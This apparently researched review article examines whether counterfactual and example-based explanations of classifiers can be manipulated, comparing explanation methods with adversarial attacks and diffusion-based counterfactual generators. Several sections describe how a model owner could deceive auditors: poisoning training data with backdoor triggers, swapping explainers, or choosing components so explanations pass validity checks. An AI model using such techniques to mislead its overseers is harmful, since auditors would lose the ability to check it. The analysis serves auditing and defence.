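# Can generated and example-based explanations of AI models be manipulated? The evidence from adversarial examples

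## Why explanations and adversarial examples come from the same search

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning concerned with why a model gives the outputs it does. Much of the work deals with classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. A large classifier may contain millions of interacting numbers, and listing them would not help a rejected loan applicant understand the decision, so researchers explain decisions in other ways. Some methods score each feature of the input by how much it contributed to the decision. Example-based explanations instead show cases, such as a typical member of the class or an altered version of the input that the model would classify differently. An explanation is called generated if software creates the case or a language model writes the explanation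 in words.

An explanation helps someone check a model only if it is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model computes or relies on. It must also be hard to tamper with, so that nobody can change the explanation without changing what the model does. Explanation integrity means having both properties. Much of the evidence on whether generated and example-based explanations have integrity comes from the study of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model's output changes, although a person sees no reason for it to change. In images, the alteration is often too faint to notice.

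The two fields overlap in the counterfactual explanation, a similar but altered input that the model would decide differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect, with European data protection law in mind. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000 a year and would have approved it if she earned £45,000. She can act on this information or dispute it, and the bank doesn't have to reveal the inner workings of its model.

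### One objective, two uses

To find such an altered input, a computer searches for the x' that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x') − y)² + d(x, x')

Here x is the original input, x' is the altered input, f(x') is the model's output for x', and y is the output the searcher wants. The first term is large when f(x') is far from y. The second term, d, measures how far x' is from x. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and solve for x', then raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y. Because this search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

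Nothing in the expression refers to explaining. DeepFool is a standard attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and Wachter and colleagues themselves called its output "a counterfactual by a different name".

A small made-up case shows the overlap exactly. Suppose a lender's model computes

score = 2 × income + tenure − 10,

with income in tens of thousands of pounds and tenure in years at the current job, and the lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with income 3 and tenure 2 scores −2. The score rises fastest in the direction (2, 1), and a step of t times that direction adds 5t to it. She needs 2 more points, so t is 0.4 and the change is (0.8, 0.4). That takes her to (3.8, 2.4), where the score is zero, and no shorter straight-line move gets there. With squared distance for d, the search at λ = 1 stops short, at a score of about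 −0.33; at λ = 10 it gets to −0.04, and as λ grows it closes in on (3.8, 2.4).

DeepFool divides the missing score by the squared length of the gradient, then multiplies the gradient by the result to get the step. Here the step is 2/5 of (2, 1), which is (0.8, 0.4) again. A loan officer would advise the applicant to earn £38,000 and stay in the job until they reach 2.4 years, while a fraudster would write the same two figures on the form.

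The answer depends on d, which is not part of the model. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, raising income alone by 1 gives a distance of 1, while the mixed move gives 1.2, so the explanation becomes "earn £40,000". Wachter and colleagues recommend this kind of distance because it tends to produce explanations that change few features, and they divide each change by how much that feature typically varies. If tenure typically varies by 3 and income by 1, adding two years of tenure becomes the smallest change, and the applicant is told she needs two more years of tenure.

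They found the same effect on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the mean. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search gave a grade average of 8.4, which no student has, and an exam score of 20.6. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the search on the same network gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

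*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method with two attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner. For a linear score with weights w and a gap m between the present score and the target, the step that lands exactly on the target is (m/‖w‖²)·w, the formula that gave (0.8, 0.4) above. With suitable settings, all three methods take this step. The paper gives a finite weight on the distance term at which this happens, but by its own closed-form solution, the counterfactual search reaches the target exactly only as that weight goes to zero, so the equivalence is better read as a limit. For other settings, the paper proves upper bounds on the distance between the counterfactual and the adversarial example. These bounds tend to be tighter for inputs near the decision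 boundary. For curved models, they hold for a linear approximation around the input.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on three datasets: Adult (48,842 people, predicting income above $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, predicting release on bail) and German Credit (1,000 applications). No measured distance exceeded its bound, but this is weak evidence of similarity because the bounds were fairly loose on the two larger datasets. The rank correlations are stronger evidence. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then compared the rankings. On neural networks trained on COMPAS and Adult, Wachter and colleagues' method had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with the two attacks, where 1 means identical rankings. To keep the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues let every feature change. A lender giving real advice would have to hold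 age fixed, so its counterfactuals would probably look less like attacks than these figures suggest.

### What tells them apart

If the search is the same, the difference has to lie in the result or in what people do with it. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) places the difference in the result. It defines both counterfactuals and adversarial examples as lying within a user-chosen distance of the original. Both must also be valid, meaning that the model being explained assigns them to the target class. They differ only in realism, which is how probable the example is under the distribution of real data. A counterfactual's probability is above some threshold, and an adversarial example's is below it. On this view, (3.8, 2.4) explains the refusal if applicants like that turn up reasonably often.

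Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Vaeth and colleagues use one that a generator has learned from data. The generator is the model that makes the explanation, not the one being explained. Theirs is a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator. They score realism by how many more bits it takes to encode the example than the original. The difference should be close to zero for a realistic example and large for an adversarial one. This has the advantage of making realism measurable, but the result depends partly on a second model.

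Attackers can use generators too. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that searches inside a generator's compressed representation of the data, with the "natural adversarial example" attack, which searches the same way. They prove that the two methods have identical objectives if they use the same generator and the same way of mapping inputs into it, and no features are held fixed. In their experiments on neural networks, the two methods' feature rankings agreed at 0.98 to 1.00, while methods with a generator agreed with methods without one at only 0.63 to 0.74. Using a generator therefore changes the results considerably for both attackers and explainers, and a successful natural adversarial example counts as a counterfactual by the realism criterion.

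Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, instead uses the true class to distinguish the two. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He imagines a classifier that is always correct. The search can still turn an image of a 3 into the nearest image that the classifier labels a 9, and since the classifier is never wrong, that image really is a 9. This classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two terms cannot mean the same thing.

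The two criteria classify one of Freiesleben's examples differently. A loan applicant finds that she will get the loan if she claims to have two more pets than she does. An application with two more pets is realistic, so it is a counterfactual by Vaeth and colleagues' definitions. But the claim doesn't change her creditworthiness, so for Freiesleben it is an adversarial example. Conversely, a slightly garbled image with no true class can be adversarial for Vaeth and colleagues, but not for Freiesleben, who requires a true class for the model to get wrong.

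Freiesleben's criterion seems closer to what matters to someone auditing a lender, which is whether the feature that changed the decision should have changed it. But the criterion is hard to apply. Freiesleben concedes that true labels are expensive or unknown, and suggests that a causal model of the domain might replace them, though such models are also hard to get. Lending has a further problem, which Browne and Swift (2020) describe in *Semantics and explanation*. When an institution uses a prediction to decide who gets credit, the prediction determines the outcome, so there is no independent fact to check it against. The criterion is easier to apply to images, because a person can look at them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies it this way, calling a counterfactual for "smiling" true when the mouth has changed so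 that the person really is smiling.

Browne and Swift think that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ only in what the inputs mean to people. A loan applicant understands income and tenure, but not the redness of one pixel. They reject the two reasons that Wachter and colleagues had given for the difference. The first was that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many features. But Su and colleagues changed a single pixel, which is about as sparse and visible as a change can be, and the classifier still failed without anyone learning why. The second was that adversarial images do not come from a "possible world". But other researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras and fooled classifiers with the photographs, so such images can exist in the physical world.

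Freiesleben answers that meaning cannot be the whole difference between explanations and adversarial examples either, since people have built attacks on tabular data by altering features that experts consider irrelevant, and others have made counterfactual images that seem to make sense. This seems right as a point about definitions, but Browne and Swift still explain well why the same search tends to produce advice when the input is a form and noise when it is a photograph. Freiesleben adds that the space of possible images is enormous compared with the training data, so the nearest point with a different label is likely to be one where the model is unreliable.

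These distinctions don't concern whether an explanation is faithful to the model. An adversarial example is valid because the model does change its output there, and a report of that change is true. Filtering for realism discards some of these true reports because people cannot use them. If the model relies on patterns that people cannot see, the remaining images may make it look better than it is.

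### Misleading by accident and misleading on purpose

An explanation can mislead even when nobody is trying to deceive. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) notes that gradient attacks on undefended models often produce imperceptible noise instead of a meaningful change. A similar search run honestly to explain a model can produce much the same result. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) compared several ways of making counterfactual images and found them prone to producing adversarial examples. One of them, REVISE, did better on pictures of clothing but gave adversarial-looking results on handwritten digits. This evidence is modest, since it rests on a judgement by eye of seven selected images in a paper proposing a rival method.

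Manipulation requires a person with an aim. Often this is the model owner, who controls the model, and the target is an auditor who uses explanations to check it. Accidental failures are not aimed at particular cases, so a decent sample has a fair chance of catching them. A manipulator can look for the cases the auditor will check and manipulate only those. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort the known attacks by what the manipulator changes. Their list covers the first four rows of the table below, and the fifth needs no technical attack.

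| What changes | What the manipulator tries to keep | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The decision on it | A slightly altered form draws the same refusal with different advice |
| The training data | A model that appears normal | Planted loan records lead the trained model to yield different explanations |
| The model | Its decisions on ordinary applicants | A retrained model refuses the same people and gives harmless-looking reasons |
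| The explainer | The model itself | A new distance function turns "earn £40,000" into "stay two more years" |
| The presentation | Model and explainer | The lender shows one true counterfactual and withholds another |

Some attacks combine rows. In a backdoor attack, for example, the manipulator poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves, or its explanation changes, only when an input contains a secret trigger. The input row includes the best-known attacks, which target saliency maps. These maps mark the parts of an image that mattered to the classifier.

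The last two rows deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because everything the applicant hears can be true. In the worked example, (4, 2) and (3, 4) both reach the boundary, and a lender that prefers customers to stay in their jobs can mention only the second. Freiesleben gives a nastier variant, a genuine counterfactual with an added change of gender that has no effect on the decision. The model still approves the altered application, but the applicant will conclude that her gender counted against her. He therefore requires a counterfactual to be the nearest input that changes the decision. Vaeth and colleagues' definition requires only closeness within a threshold, so it would allow the version with the added gender change.

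Requiring the nearest counterfactual is difficult in practice. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) observes that most methods for computing counterfactuals are heuristics. An auditor who receives a counterfactual that is not the nearest may therefore be unable to tell whether the search missed the nearest one or someone deliberately chose another. Omission is also a problem. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect.

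Which manipulations succeed also depends on what people can see. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, build a framework around this. The ordinary adversarial example assumes that people see only the input. If they also see the output, they can notice that a stop sign has been mislabelled and step in, unless events move too fast, as in a self-driving car. But showing people the output also makes a new attack possible. If a doctor has misread a scan that the model classifies correctly, an attacker can alter the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor.

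An attacker has more options when people see an explanation as well as the model's decision. The attacker can make the explanation wrong while the decision stays correct. For example, a model might properly refuse a loan but give the wrong reason, and the applicant then spends a year fixing something that did not matter. The attacker can also make the decision wrong and the explanation support it, which Vadillo and colleagues regard as the most direct extension of the adversarial example. Or the attacker can make the decision wrong while the explanation fits the true class, though people are likely to miss the attack only if the explanation is ambiguous enough to fit both classes.

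They argue that any of these will work against a user with no expertise, as in banking, where the criteria are secret, but that only ambiguity will work against a real expert. The form of the explanation matters too. An attack on a prototype explanation, which justifies a class by resemblance to typical members, should pick prototypes whose key features people can find in the input. An attack on a counterfactual can point to irrelevant features. This reasoning implies that a loan applicant is about the easiest person to fool, but no trial on people supports it.

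### Why stability is not faithfulness

One natural defence is to require explanations to be stable, meaning that they change little when the input, the data or the model changes little. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures stability to input changes with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a given radius. Lower scores mean more stable explanations, but an explainer can get the best possible score, zero, by returning the same explanation every time, whatever the model does. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the same point about a related measure, under which a system that gives every instance the same explanation is perfectly stable, however wrong the explanation is.

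Faithfulness needs its own test. One such test, infidelity, treats the explanation as a set of weights that predict how the score will move. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes it as the average of

(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

over a chosen set of changes I to the input, where φ is the explanation and s the model's score. In the lending model, an explainer that always answers (2, 1) predicts every change exactly and has infidelity zero. Suppose another always answers (1, 2), telling every applicant that a year of tenure counts for twice as much as £10,000 of income. Lower income by one unit and it predicts a fall of 1 where the score falls by 2; lower tenure by one and it predicts 2 where the fall is 1. Its infidelity over those two changes is 1. Both explainers have a max-sensitivity of zero, so no test of stability can tell the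 true one from the false one.

The constant answer (2, 1) is right only because this model is linear. In a nonlinear model, the importance of income differs between applicants, so making an explanation more stable by ignoring those differences makes it less faithful. But *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* also shows that lowering sensitivity in a suitable way can lower infidelity too.

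It is unclear how stable counterfactual explanations should be. They are as local as an explanation can be, and two similar applicants on either side of a bend in the decision boundary may need quite different changes to cross it by the shortest route. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* concludes that stability still lacks a proper definition. Faithfulness is also unsettled for counterfactuals. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds that its definitions vary more for example-based explanations than for explanations that can simulate the model's output. Validity is the easiest property to check, since one query shows whether the altered input changes the model's decision. This check catches a lender who invents a counterfactual, but not one who chooses between (4, 2) and (3, 4), because both are valid.

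## Counterfactual images made by diffusion models

Searching for the smallest change to a photograph that flips a classifier's decision usually produces faint noise. Since 2022, researchers have used diffusion models to make the same search produce visible changes, such as stripes that turn a cheetah into a tiger. These images can look very convincing, but both the classifier under study and the diffusion model shape them, and some methods add a second classifier. An auditor therefore has to find out which model added the stripes.

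### How the method works

To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real photographs in small steps until only noise is left, and train a network to estimate the noise at each step. The trained network can then start from pure noise and gradually remove it to produce a new image. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) adapts this process to explain classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its method, DVCE, uses a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that anything specific to a class, such as tigers, would have to come from a classifier.

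A picture that began as pure noise would have nothing to do with the original photograph, so DVCE starts halfway, at step 100 of 200. The partly noised image is

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is the original, ε is random noise and a is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At the halfway point, much of the rough structure of the photograph survives, but the fine detail is gone. The generator has to fill in new detail, and the classifier can influence what it fills in.

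At each denoising step, the generator proposes a slightly cleaner image. DVCE shifts this proposal in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class. This direction is the gradient of the score, and the shift is called classifier guidance. But most classifiers have learned only from clean photographs, and their gradients on noisy images mean little. DVCE therefore estimates the clean image first, by solving the equation above for x with the generator's own noise estimate ε̂:

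x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a

Suppose a is 0.64, a pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise at that pixel is 1. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the generator estimates the noise as 0.9, its guess for the clean pixel is (1 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575. The classifier scores the cleaned-up image, and the computer traces the score back through the generator to calculate how to change the noisy image.

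A second term pulls the picture towards the original, with distance measured as the sum of absolute pixel differences. DVCE scales both pulls to length one, weights them by 0.1 for the classifier and 0.15 for the distance, and multiplies the result by the size of the generator's proposal. With this scaling, Augustin and colleagues could use the same settings across images and classifiers, whereas an earlier method, Blended Diffusion, needed new settings for each image.

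All of this still fails on an ordinary classifier. In one example, Augustin and colleagues steered a photograph of a ladybird towards "weevil" using the gradients of Swin, an accurate network with no defence against attacks. Swin gave the result a 99% probability of being a weevil, although hardly anything in the picture had changed. Even with a generator, the search had found something very like an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues blame the gradients of ordinary classifiers, which are noisy and follow visible features poorly. An adversarially robust classifier, trained so that small changes to the input rarely change its output, has more meaningful gradients. But robust classifiers are less accurate, and a method that explained only those would leave out most of the models people want explained.

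DVCE's solution is cone projection, which uses the gradients of a robust classifier to help explain an ordinary one. The cone contains all directions within 30° of the ordinary classifier's gradient. If the robust classifier's gradient lies inside the cone, DVCE follows it. Otherwise, DVCE follows the direction on the edge of the cone that is nearest to the robust gradient.

Suppose the ordinary gradient points along (1, 0) and the robust one along (0, 1). The nearest edge direction is (cos 30°, sin 30°), or about (0.87, 0.50). A step that way still raises the ordinary classifier's score, but it also moves a good distance along the robust gradient. Angles close to 90° are typical here because the images have almost 200,000 pixel values, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. The paper states that the projected step always raises the ordinary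 classifier's score. By its own formula, however, the step reverses if the two gradients are more than 120° apart, though this is probably rare.

Augustin and colleagues reported quantitative results for DVCE only on a robust classifier, where the method doesn't need the cone. The 20 participants in their user study found the changes meaningful in 62% of DVCE's images, compared with 48% and 39% for two rival methods. For ordinary classifiers, which the cone was designed for, the main text shows only selected images.

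### A test on seven networks

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing numbers in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, a year before the same group proposed the realism criterion described earlier. They took 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes, including cheetah, coral reef and mashed potato, and steered each towards eleven target classes. They repeated this for seven networks and all four combinations of using or omitting the cone and the clean-image estimate, producing 92,400 images.

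One of the seven networks, Madry, was the robust classifier that DVCE uses. AlexNet, ConvNeXt, Swin and SimCLR had no defence, and UnetE was partly robust. The seventh was an untrained copy of AlexNet with random weights.

Adversarial examples can be valid too, so Väth and colleagues adopted Freiesleben's criterion and asked whether each image really belongs to the target class. There were too many images for people to inspect, so they used the other trained networks' classifications instead of human judgments. The table gives the share of images classified as the target class, first by the network under study and then by the other networks. It covers only the closest pairs of classes, such as cheetah and leopard, with 300 images per network for each version of the method.

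| Network under study | Own verdict, with cone | Other networks, with cone | Own verdict, no cone | Other networks, no cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (robust) | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| UnetE (partly robust) | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
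| Untrained | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

AlexNet, UnetE, ConvNeXt and Swin assigned 90–99% of their own counterfactuals to the target class. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the other networks did so less than half the time. By this test, most of DVCE's images for these networks were adversarial examples, even with the generator and the cone in place. The other networks assigned about 70% of the robust classifier's images to the target class.

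Some of the disagreement comes from the checking networks. AlexNet is right on only 63% of ImageNet photographs and Madry on 58%, so they would also reject many photographs of real leopards. ConvNeXt and Swin are better checks because they are right on about 87%. They put 38–64% of the images made for the other three networks in the target class, compared with 66–69% of those made for Madry, so a smaller gap remains. The results also varied a lot between pairs of classes, and with only six pairs the exact percentages are not very reliable.

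The effect of the cone is large by comparison. When Väth and colleagues removed it, agreement for the same four networks fell by a further 0.26 to 0.39. Validity, the share of images that a network itself assigns to the target class, fell much less. ConvNeXt still assigned 83% of its images to the target class, while no other network assigned more than about 20% of those images to it. A developer who checked only validity would hardly have noticed that the images had stopped showing the target class.

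Removing the clean-image estimate cut ConvNeXt's own score for the target class from 95% to 37% and Swin's from 90% to 35%, but barely changed the scores of Madry and UnetE, whose training had included noisy images. The estimate therefore helps the search reach the target class, while the cone determines whether others can see that class in the image. Neither helps much when the target is very different from the original, such as turning a cheetah into a pizza. For such pairs, agreement on the four networks' images fell by another 0.14 to 0.35. The method still returns a picture in these cases, but the picture contains no sign of the problem.

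Realism scores would not have revealed the problem. Väth and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic sets. ConvNeXt's images had the best score, 0.80. The robust classifier's images had one of the worst, 1.87, although other networks recognised far more of them than of ConvNeXt's. Part of the reason may be that the score favours images that barely change the original photograph. Augustin and colleagues and later authors have pointed out that most of the pixels in such images are still those of a real photograph.

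### What the untrained network shows

An untrained network has learned nothing about leopards or carbonara, so a counterfactual has nothing to reveal. The network never assigned an image to the target class, but the other networks assigned 14–23% of the images generated for it to that class. When Väth and colleagues removed the cone, this fell to 0–4%. The recognisable leopards had therefore come from the borrowed robust classifier.

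The geometry of the cone shows how this can happen. An untrained network's gradient is close to a random direction, so it is roughly perpendicular to the robust classifier's gradient. Each unit step then has a component of 0.87 along the random direction and 0.50 along the robust classifier's gradient. Over a hundred steps, the random components may well mostly cancel out, or the generator may remove them as noise, while the robust components keep moving the image towards a leopard.

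As a simple fix, Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any image that the network under study does not assign to the target class. This would have removed all of the untrained network's images but only 5% of ConvNeXt's. The remaining ConvNeXt images could still contain features that came only from the robust classifier.

The cone's images still carry some information about the classifier under study. When Swin was used to check the images, the untrained network with the cone had reached the target class in 14% of cases, ConvNeXt without the cone in 20%, and ConvNeXt with the cone in 54%. If the borrowed gradients alone were responsible, ConvNeXt with the cone should have done no better than the untrained network with it. It seems that the two gradients work together, and that a viewer cannot tell from the finished image which features came from which gradient.

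Väth and colleagues also argue that low agreement should not count against the method, because an explanation is supposed to show how the classifier behaves. If small, otherwise meaningless changes are enough to make ConvNeXt classify a cheetah as a leopard, then ConvNeXt relies on features that have little to do with leopards, and users should trust it less. This argument is good and fits the earlier point that a report of an adversarial example can be true, but it works best for the version without the cone, where only the classifier's gradients steer the generator. With the cone, low agreement understates the problem, because the robust classifier has already made the images look more sensible than ConvNeXt alone would have.

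### Realism against faithfulness

Designers of these methods therefore face a dilemma. If the generator constrains the search only weakly, adversarial changes get through and the user sees an image that looks just like the original. A strong generator, or one combined with a robust classifier, produces a recognizable leopard, but its features may come from what the generator or the robust classifier has learned about leopards rather than from the model being explained.

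Suppose a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on. A faithful counterfactual for a horse on a beach would put grass under the horse. A generator that has learned what cows look like may add grass, horns and an udder, because they appear together in its training photographs. The resulting image is realistic, and it is valid because the classifier now labels it "cow". But a viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on horns.

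Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that an ugly counterfactual that shows the features a classifier uses is better than a beautiful one that doesn't. They criticize the field for borrowing its goals from image editing. They add that realism doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because a classifier can behave oddly in small regions of the space of realistic images, and a search for the smallest change that flips the class tends to find those regions.

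None of the papers on these methods tests a deliberate attack, but the designs make one possible. A model owner who supplies counterfactual images to an auditor could choose the generator, the robust classifier and the width of the cone without changing the classifier being audited. A wider cone would give the robust classifier more influence over the images, which would still pass the auditor's validity check. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the components, and by running an untrained network through the same pipeline to see how much of the picture appears without a trained classifier. The second test takes little effort, but surprisingly, later papers have not made it routine.

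### Filtering and smoothing the search

One way to do without the robust classifier is to clean the image repeatedly during an ordinary attack. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) does this with a method called ACE. In each cycle, a diffusion model adds a little noise to the image, typically 5 steps out of 50, and removes it before the image goes to the classifier. The attack then adjusts the image to raise the target score, and the cycle repeats 50 times. Faint adversarial noise rarely survives the cleaning, so the attack has to make changes that do. In a second stage, ACE marks the regions that changed most, restores the original photograph everywhere else and uses the diffusion model to blend the changed and restored regions.

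On photographs of faces, ACE flipped the "smiling" decision in 99.9% of cases. It did less well on ImageNet, where it flipped between 47% and 97% of a ResNet50 classifier's decisions across three pairs of classes and two distance measures. Zebras and sorrel horses were the hardest pair.

Jeanneret and colleagues also used real photographs to test what their counterfactuals suggested, which most papers in this area don't do. Many of the counterfactuals that turned "young" into "old" added a frown. When the researchers photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, the classifier labelled the person old with the frown and young without it. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. The generator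 cannot have introduced these effects, because the photographs were taken with a camera. This is very little evidence, but it is better evidence of faithfulness than another realism score would be.

Bender and colleagues later found that ACE's success depends heavily on the task. They tested whether each counterfactual also changed the decision of a second model, trained to imitate the first from a different random start. A change that exploits an accident in the first model's weights should fail on the second. For smiling faces, 98% of ACE's counterfactuals passed. For a dataset of tissue slides in which the source hospital indicated the diagnosis, only 29% did. Two related diffusion methods, DiME and FastDiME, did worse than ACE on most of the tasks, with pass rates as low as 11%.

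Their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer, addresses the quirks. It trains a smoothed copy of the classifier and uses the copy's gradients to guide the search, while a diffusion model keeps the image realistic. The search stops when the original classifier changes its decision. The method passed the test most often in four of the six settings. In a fifth, ACE scored 100%, but only on the 3.4% of images for which it had flipped the decision. Both the diffusion model and the smoothing seem necessary. On a simple artificial dataset, the pass rate fell from 96% to 41% without the diffusion model, and the search flipped only 2% of decisions without the smoothing.

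This test is somewhat circular because the model that does the checking and the model that guides the search are both distilled copies, and changes that work on one may well work on the other. Two other results in the paper don't have this weakness.

The first uses the artificial dataset, pictures of a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the true class, but the background's brightness tends to vary with it, and the classifier had learned to rely on the background. The right explanation is therefore known, which is rare, and a faithful counterfactual changes the background. Bender and colleagues measured how often each method did so, as a percentage of how often it should have. The smooth explorer scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%.

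The second result is that the smooth explorer's images were more useful for correcting the classifier. A simulated user who knew the right answers used the counterfactuals to correct the training data, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. On faces with a copyright tag that revealed the label, this removed 70% of the classifier's errors with the smooth explorer, compared with 38% with ACE and 3% with DiME. The advantage was smaller on the tissue slides, where the figures were 22% for the smooth explorer and 16% for the next best method.

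Smoothing is a drawback for some auditors, though, because it directs the search towards the classifier's broad tendencies and away from its local irregularities. This helps someone who wants to repair a model that judges images by their background, but someone who wants to know whether a criminal could get past the model with a sticker needs to find those irregularities.

### Generators that know the class

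Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object to the cone because a supporting model can hide what the classifier under study contributes. Their method, ECED, uses no robust classifier. It first computes a heat map of the pixels that mattered most for the original class, then edits only that region, inside the compressed representation used by the image generator Stable Diffusion. It sets gradients that would alter the rest of the picture to zero, so the classifier's influence has to build up in that region over many rounds.

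ECED flipped 98.5–100% of decisions on the three pairs of ImageNet classes that Jeanneret and colleagues had used, with the same type of classifier, and changed the background very little. However, Stable Diffusion works from text, and ECED gives it the name of the target class. Unlike DVCE's generator, it can draw a Persian cat from the name alone. If a short-haired cat grows long fluffy fur, the fur may therefore come from the classifier's guidance or from the prompt. Luu and colleagues check this with heat maps for a few finished images, which highlight the areas around the new features. The heat maps show that the classifier responds to the fur once it is there, but not that the classifier caused it to be added. The main comparison includes no check by other classifiers. A high score on such a check would be hard to interpret anyway, because the class name in the prompt could be enough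 to produce it.

Methods based on flow matching run into a related problem. A flow-matching model learns a velocity for every point and follows these velocities along a smooth path from one set of images to another, whereas a diffusion model removes noise in random steps. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first removes the information tied to an image's current class and then adds the information for the target class, in many small leaps. It uses the classifier to provide class labels for training and to check when the image has reached the target class. It doesn't need the classifier's gradients, so it can even explain the decisions of human annotators.

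LeapFactual has a second version, called "reliable", that keeps changing the image after the classifier has changed its decision. It does this because the classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place, so an image that has just crossed it may not yet be a good example of the new class. In a test on photographs of galaxies, a classifier trained on a fifth of the data was 81.1% accurate. Adding a full set of ordinary counterfactuals to its training data lowered accuracy to 79.7%, while adding the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%.

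Cao and colleagues explain that the ordinary counterfactuals sit on the weak classifier's mistaken boundary, while the reliable ones lie closer to the true boundary. The reliable ones are therefore more useful for training a better classifier but less useful for auditing the weak one, because the auditor wants to know where the mistaken boundary is. "Reliable" here means faithful to galaxies. The ordinary counterfactuals explain the model better, and the loss of accuracy they caused is a sign that they reflected its errors.

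*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) learns a path directly from the source image to an image of the target class. In training, it pairs each image with a similar one that the classifier puts in the target class, and penalises paths that do not lead to the desired decision. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, all of its counterfactuals reached their target class, compared with 16% for FastDiME.

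In most of CounterFlow's published examples, the classifier's decision changes early in the path, and the developers say the rest of the path makes the change plausible but isn't needed to cause it. The final image therefore mostly shows what the target class looks like. An auditor would learn more about the classifier from the frame at which the decision changed, which CounterFlow could supply without extra computation. The choice of classifiers also makes it hard to judge whether the method is faithful. The handwritten-digit classifier was 99.9% accurate and the CIFAR-10 classifier was 94.8% accurate. When a classifier is almost never wrong, an image of what the classifier treats as a 5 looks the same as an image of a real 5, so it's hard to tell which one the method shows. Classifiers with known faults, like the one that classified squares by their background, are a much harder test.

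Some generators do not use the classifier. In classifier-free guidance, developers train a diffusion model with class labels. At each step of generation, the computer compares the model's noise estimates with and without the label, then moves further in the direction of the difference. This can turn a photograph of a horse into a convincing cow. But the picture shows what the scene would look like with a cow in it, while an auditor wants to know what would make a particular classifier label the image "cow". If the classifier were replaced with one that relies on the grass, the method would produce an identical picture from the same random noise, so the picture cannot explain either classifier. Running a classifier on the finished image shows whether the image is valid, but the classifier had no influence on what changed.

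### No generator, or a different classifier

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, draw the opposite conclusion and do not use a generator. They object to explaining one black box with another, particularly in medicine, where there is often too little data to train a good generator. Their method starts from a scan that a classifier has labelled healthy and finds the most similar scan that the classifier has labelled diseased. For the diseased scan, they have already computed a smallest set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to label it diseased when all other pixels are masked. The method then chooses a small rectangle in the healthy scan and moves the brightness values inside it step by step towards those of the pixels in this set. If the classifier's decision does not change, the method tries a larger rectangle.

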